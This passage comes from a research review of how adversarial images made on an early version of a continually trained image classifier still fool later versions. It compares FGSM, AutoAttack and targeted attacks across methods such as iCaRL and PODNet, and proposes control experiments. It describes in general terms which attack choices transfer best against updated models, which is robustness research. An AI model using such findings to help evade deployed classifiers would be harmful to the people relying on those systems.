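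The main success rates can't separate the effect of similarity between versions from that of falling robustness. All the attacks are tested on the same final version, so the steepness of its loss may explain why old attacks succeed so often, but not why attacks from one source work better than those from another. To isolate alignment, researchers could use a fixed set of images and divide the rise in loss from the old attack by the rise from a direct attack on the final version. In the linear approximation, this ratio is $\cos\phi$.

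### A control with independently trained models

Some transfer would occur even if the two versions shared no weights. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the ImageNet classifier Inception v4 had an error rate of 70.5% under a one-step attack with a random start computed on Inception v4 itself, and 37.2% when the attack was computed on Inception v3, a separately trained network. Ding and colleagues argue that transfer also stays high after retraining on the same data with a new random initialization or in a new order.

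GDumb is a rough control in Kim and Lee's results because its versions don't inherit weights. On Split-CIFAR100, FGSM attacks made on its first version transfer as well as those made on iCaRL's, so high transfer does not require inherited weights. With AutoAttack, attacks made on GDumb's first version transfer the least of the four methods, which would fit the idea that inherited weights help transfer. But attacks made on its third to eighth versions succeed 50% to 55% of the time, more often than those from ER-ACE (35% to 42%) and ER-AML (28% to 40%).

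This control is imperfect because GDumb's versions learn from many of the same stored images, and because the four methods produce final models that differ in accuracy and fragility. GDumb's FGSM result also needs checking, since the success rate jumps from 71.3% with the eighth version to 97.2% with the ninth, well above the 80.2% for a direct attack.

A better control would be to train two classifiers, A and B, through the same stages with different random initializations and data orders. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) used two copies of Inception v3 in this way for ordinary training. Researchers would then attack the final version of A with images made on an early version of A and on the matching version of B. The success rate of the images from B would measure ordinary transfer, and any additional success of those from A would measure the effect of shared history. Random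 changes of the same size would show how many errors occur without transfer.

Testing whether protection against forgetting increases transfer would also require a comparison with plain fine-tuning. In the class-incremental setting, a fine-tuned network misclassifies almost all images from early classes, which leaves few correct predictions for an old attack to change. The task-incremental setting would leave more correctly classified images to compare.

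### Why AutoAttack carries over less well

Against ER-ACE on Split-CIFAR100, AutoAttack images made on the first version of the classifier succeed 44.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for those made directly on the version under attack. FGSM images made on the first version succeed 83.6% of the time. An attacker with only the old version would therefore do better with FGSM, even though AutoAttack is the strongest direct attack.

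Part of the reason may be that AutoAttack stops at the first of its four attacks that fools the source model, even if the image only just crosses that model's decision boundary. One of the four, FAB, searches for the smallest change that works. Demontis and colleagues explain that attacks transfer better when the source model misclassifies the image with high confidence.

In the two-input classifier, for example, changing each input by 0.061 moves the cat to $(0.539,\ 0.361)$, where the old score is −0.005 and the old version classifies it as "dog". The updated score $3x_1 - 4x_2$ is still 0.173, so the new version classifies it as "cat". The full change of 0.1 makes both versions classify it as "dog".

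AutoAttack's standard program also returns an image unchanged if the source classifier already misclassifies it or if all four attacks fail, whereas FGSM normally changes every image by the full epsilon. This difference could matter on Split-MNIST, where even direct AutoAttack succeeds on fewer than 20% of images for three of the methods. If it succeeds as rarely on their earlier versions, it returns most of the images unchanged.

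Overfitting to the source may also cause the drop. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes how many-step attacks can become too specific to one network's weights. The PGD results don't test this properly, because short steps leave little room for fine adjustment. Running APGD-CE alone, on every image and at the full epsilon, would show whether AutoAttack's search or its stopping rule causes the drop.

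### Attacks aimed at a particular class

Old attacks are less likely to keep working on later versions of a classifier when they must produce one particular wrong answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, tested such attacks on models that learned 100 classes in ten stages. The attacker had access only to the first version and aimed for one of its ten classes. Epsilon was 32/255, four times the usual value for CIFAR images.

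Their score is the share of attacked images that the classifier assigns to the target class, averaged over all ten versions. This table compares MIFGSM, a multi-step form of FGSM with momentum, with their own attack, which they designed to survive updates:

| Method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) | MIFGSM, CIFAR-100 (%) | MIFGSM, ImageNet-100 (%) | Longer-lasting attack, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
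| Plain fine-tuning | 26.23 | 7.29 | 9.80 | 9.38 |
| Replay | 58.38 | 13.41 | 9.36 | 37.56 |
| iCaRL | 62.85 | 17.94 | 11.08 | 36.49 |
| MEMO | 71.69 | 21.71 | 16.05 | 52.72 |
| PODNet | 55.65 | 44.17 | 68.02 | 85.30 |

On CIFAR-100, both attacks keep working longer against every method that limits forgetting than against plain fine-tuning. The choice of target class complicates using this result as evidence that limiting forgetting keeps old attacks working. A fine-tuned network soon stops predicting the labels from its first task, so an attack can't make it output the target label, though it may be just as easy to push into some other error. An attack that succeeded on 73% of images against the first version of the network and on none against the other nine would average 7.3%, almost exactly MIFGSM's score against fine-tuning.

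PODNet is harder to explain this way. It has the lowest clean accuracy of the protected methods on CIFAR-100 but by far the highest attack scores, and MIFGSM also stays effective against it the longest on ImageNet-100. PODNet's distillation preserves intermediate features as well as outputs, which may keep attack directions aligned between versions of the model. Measuring gradient alignment between versions of PODNet, and between versions of iCaRL, would test this.

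The new attack averaged 50.07% across nine methods on CIFAR-100 and 29.71% on ImageNet-100. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 31.28 points over the mean of six other attacks, several of which hardly worked. The gain over the best other attack on each dataset was about 18 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet-100. Updating a classifier therefore protects it less against targeted attacks than tests with ordinary ones suggest.

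### New classes and adversarial training

The classes a classifier learns after the leak also affect how well old attacks work. In *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, Bunzel and Schwarte (2025) tested FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting. Most adversarial images remained effective as the classifier learned more classes, but their success rose or fell depending on how similar the new classes were to the old ones. A similar new class could plausibly have either effect. If dogs are added after cats, an altered cat image that the classifier barely recognized may now look more like a dog. But learning to tell the two apart may also make the classifier rely on features that the old attack did not change.

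Adversarial training increased robustness by about 30% on average against the attacks Bunzel and Schwarte tested. It also lowered clean accuracy, and they warn that the classifier may overfit to the attacks it trains on.

Kim and Lee tried TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+ on Split-CIFAR100. All three lowered attack success rates somewhat, but FGSM images made on the ninth version could still overturn nearly 50% of the final version's correct answers. The rates for the four undefended methods were 73% to 97%. In Cho and colleagues' 2023 experiments on the same benchmark, a direct PGD attack overturned about 59% of the correct answers of an early form of FLAIR. The settings differ, but the comparison suggests the previous version may be almost as useful to an attacker as the current one.

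The benefit of adversarial training against the longer-lasting targeted attack depended on the continual-learning method. When the target class was "skyscraper", adversarial training cut the attack's average success rate from 70.97% to 41.26% for iCaRL, but only from 62.35% to 51.26% for Foster, a method that expands the network and then compresses it. Clean accuracy fell by 13 to 14 points for both methods.

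In all these tests, the attacker has only one old version. Ding and colleagues also consider an attacker who has collected several leaked versions and attacks them together, which they treat as a stronger threat. Continual learners produce a new version after every task, so success rates measured with one version at a time may understate what such an attacker could do.
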